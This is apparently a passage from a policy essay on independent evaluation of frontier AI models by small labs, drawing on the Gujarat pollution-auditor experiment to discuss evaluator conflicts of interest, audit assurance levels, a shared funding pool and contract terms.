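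Evaluators can also have reasons to exaggerate danger. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening results attract media attention, which pushes evaluators towards dramatic tests. He would separate the companies that run evaluations from the people who campaign to make evaluations compulsory.

Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees, but they answer to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) covers concerns about CAISI, the American testing centre. Although CAISI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but it is a reason for a small lab relying on CAISI to want the methods and scores in writing, so that others could judge them without having to trust the centre.

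### What changed in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different system with 473 plants.

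The researchers randomly divided the plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

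Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced it most.

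Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new system, so differences in honesty or skill between auditors can't explain the whole result. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone.

This reform would be harder to copy in AI evaluation in one respect, because two competent evaluators can get different scores if one is better at elicitation. A pollution reading has a true value that a second visit can approximate. The reform would be easier to copy in another respect, because a second evaluator who gets a model to carry out an attack shows that the first was wrong to report that it couldn't. That error matters most, and it is the one a client eager to launch would want the evaluator to make.

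Central payment could start sooner than random assignment, which is harder because it needs several qualified evaluators in each domain. If only one or two organisations can do a rigorous biology evaluation, choosing between them at random achieves little.

### Proposals for auditing frontier AI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance. The first is a time-limited audit of a particular system. It matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. The second looks at the company as a whole, uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. They suggest it as a near-term goal for developers closest to the frontier. At the fourth level,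 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do a third- or fourth-level audit.

A lab could use these levels to avoid overstating what an outside test has shown. An evaluator with a week of access through the developer's interface might reach only the first level, in which case the lab would not claim the second in a press release. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should cover only the version and uses that the evaluator examined.

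To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and industry in either direction. They also want urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work from such a system. This is the kind of overlap that concerns Leicht, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

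A common fund is one way to let labs pay for testing without choosing their evaluators, much as in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues examine how such a fund might collect money, choose qualified evaluators and pay them. In the hybrid arrangement from the section on outside evaluators, each model needs 51 person-weeks of outside work at $8,000 a week, or $408,000. Ten small labs with two models each would together pay about $8.2 million a year into the fund. Having a second evaluator repeat the tests in one domain for four of the 20 models, at 17 person-weeks per model, would add $544,000, or about 7%. The fund could therefore afford repeat tests if it could find the second evaluators.

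Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment for frontier developers, but it would suit small labs less well. They cite American nuclear plants, each of which has at least two resident inspectors. Placing two evaluators at each of ten small labs would take 20 people, almost as many as METR's entire technical staff. Periodic reviews seem a better use of evaluators at small labs. Charnock and colleagues accept such reviews as an interim measure when evaluators are scarce, with extra ones after major changes or incidents.

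None of these reforms would make a developer act on an auditor's findings. Gujarat's old system produced false reports, but the Belfer study points to a different weakness. Outside evaluators published 211 adverse findings, and companies rarely answered them in public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings, and would send serious unresolved concerns to the board. If the board failed to act, the most serious concerns could go to a government body.

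### Whether in-house testers are any more independent

A developer might reply that outsiders' conflicts of interest are no reason to keep testing in-house, because its own testers are no more independent than a paid contractor. In-house testers do often have more at stake. A tester who owns 0.1% of a lab valued at $1 billion loses $100,000 on paper if a failed test delays the launch and cuts the valuation by a tenth. The tester's manager and friends lose money too. A contractor with many clients might lose only a small part of its income.

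But in-house testers know things a contractor can't easily discover, such as which data went into training and which tests the team dropped. They also work with the model for months instead of weeks. Readers know that these testers work for the developer and can discount their conclusions accordingly. An outside report can persuade readers more than it should if they don't know who chose the evaluator or what the contract prevented it from testing. Gujarat's auditors were outsiders, and under the old system they missed or concealed most of the violations.

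The reply therefore shows that a lab shouldn't rely on in-house tests alone, but it doesn't justify buying in all the testing. Staff and contractors have different conflicts of interest and different knowledge, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. This works only if the contractor can publish its disagreements and somebody at the lab understands the subject well enough to explain them.

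### What changes for a small client

A small lab has less power over an evaluator than OpenAI or Anthropic does. If it tested two models a year under the hybrid arrangement, it would spend $816,000 a year on outside work, or $272,000 per evaluator if three split the work equally. An evaluator with 30 employees costing $300,000 each spends $9 million a year, so the lab's fees would cover about 3% of its costs. The evaluator could afford to lose such a client and has little reason to soften a report to keep it. It also has less reason to give the lab its best people or to rearrange its schedule around the lab's launch.

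The lab is also less able to dispute a report. Suppose the evaluator finds that the model completed a difficult attack, but the lab suspects the answer had leaked into the training data. A cyber specialist could read the transcript and check the data, perhaps within a day. Without one, the lab would have to either delay the launch over a possible mistake or dismiss a finding that might be correct.

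Mistakes in the lab's favour are more dangerous, because nobody there has a reason to look for them. If the testers report that the model failed every task, the managers will be pleased, and a broken tool could go unnoticed. The lab's small in-house team should therefore check welcome results at least as carefully as unwelcome ones.

A large developer can send a full report to a board committee that is independent of its managers. A young company's board may consist of founders and investors, who all want the model to launch. The company could appoint one director with no shares, or pay an outside expert, to receive the full report and confirm that the public version is a fair summary.

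A small lab could also offer better terms than OpenAI's pilot, at little cost:

- The contract lists the model versions, domains and access that the evaluation covers, and the evaluator may say publicly if the lab later narrows them.
- The lab pays in advance, whatever the result.
- The lab may redact hazardous details and specific trade secrets, and the evaluator says whether each redaction affects the conclusions.
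- The evaluator can publish on a fixed date, no later than the model's release, unless a flaw that attackers could exploit needs a short delay.
- Named engineers may speak freely to the evaluator about the tests and the training, and the lab promises not to punish them for it.
- The lab publishes a reply to every adverse finding.

A small lab would give up less than a large one by accepting these terms, because it has fewer products and internal systems to keep secret. A capability test also rarely requires the evaluator to publish training methods. The main risk is that the evaluator will publish a mistaken result that damages the lab's reputation. The lab can reduce that risk by asking for a week to correct factual errors, while the evaluator keeps the final say over the text.
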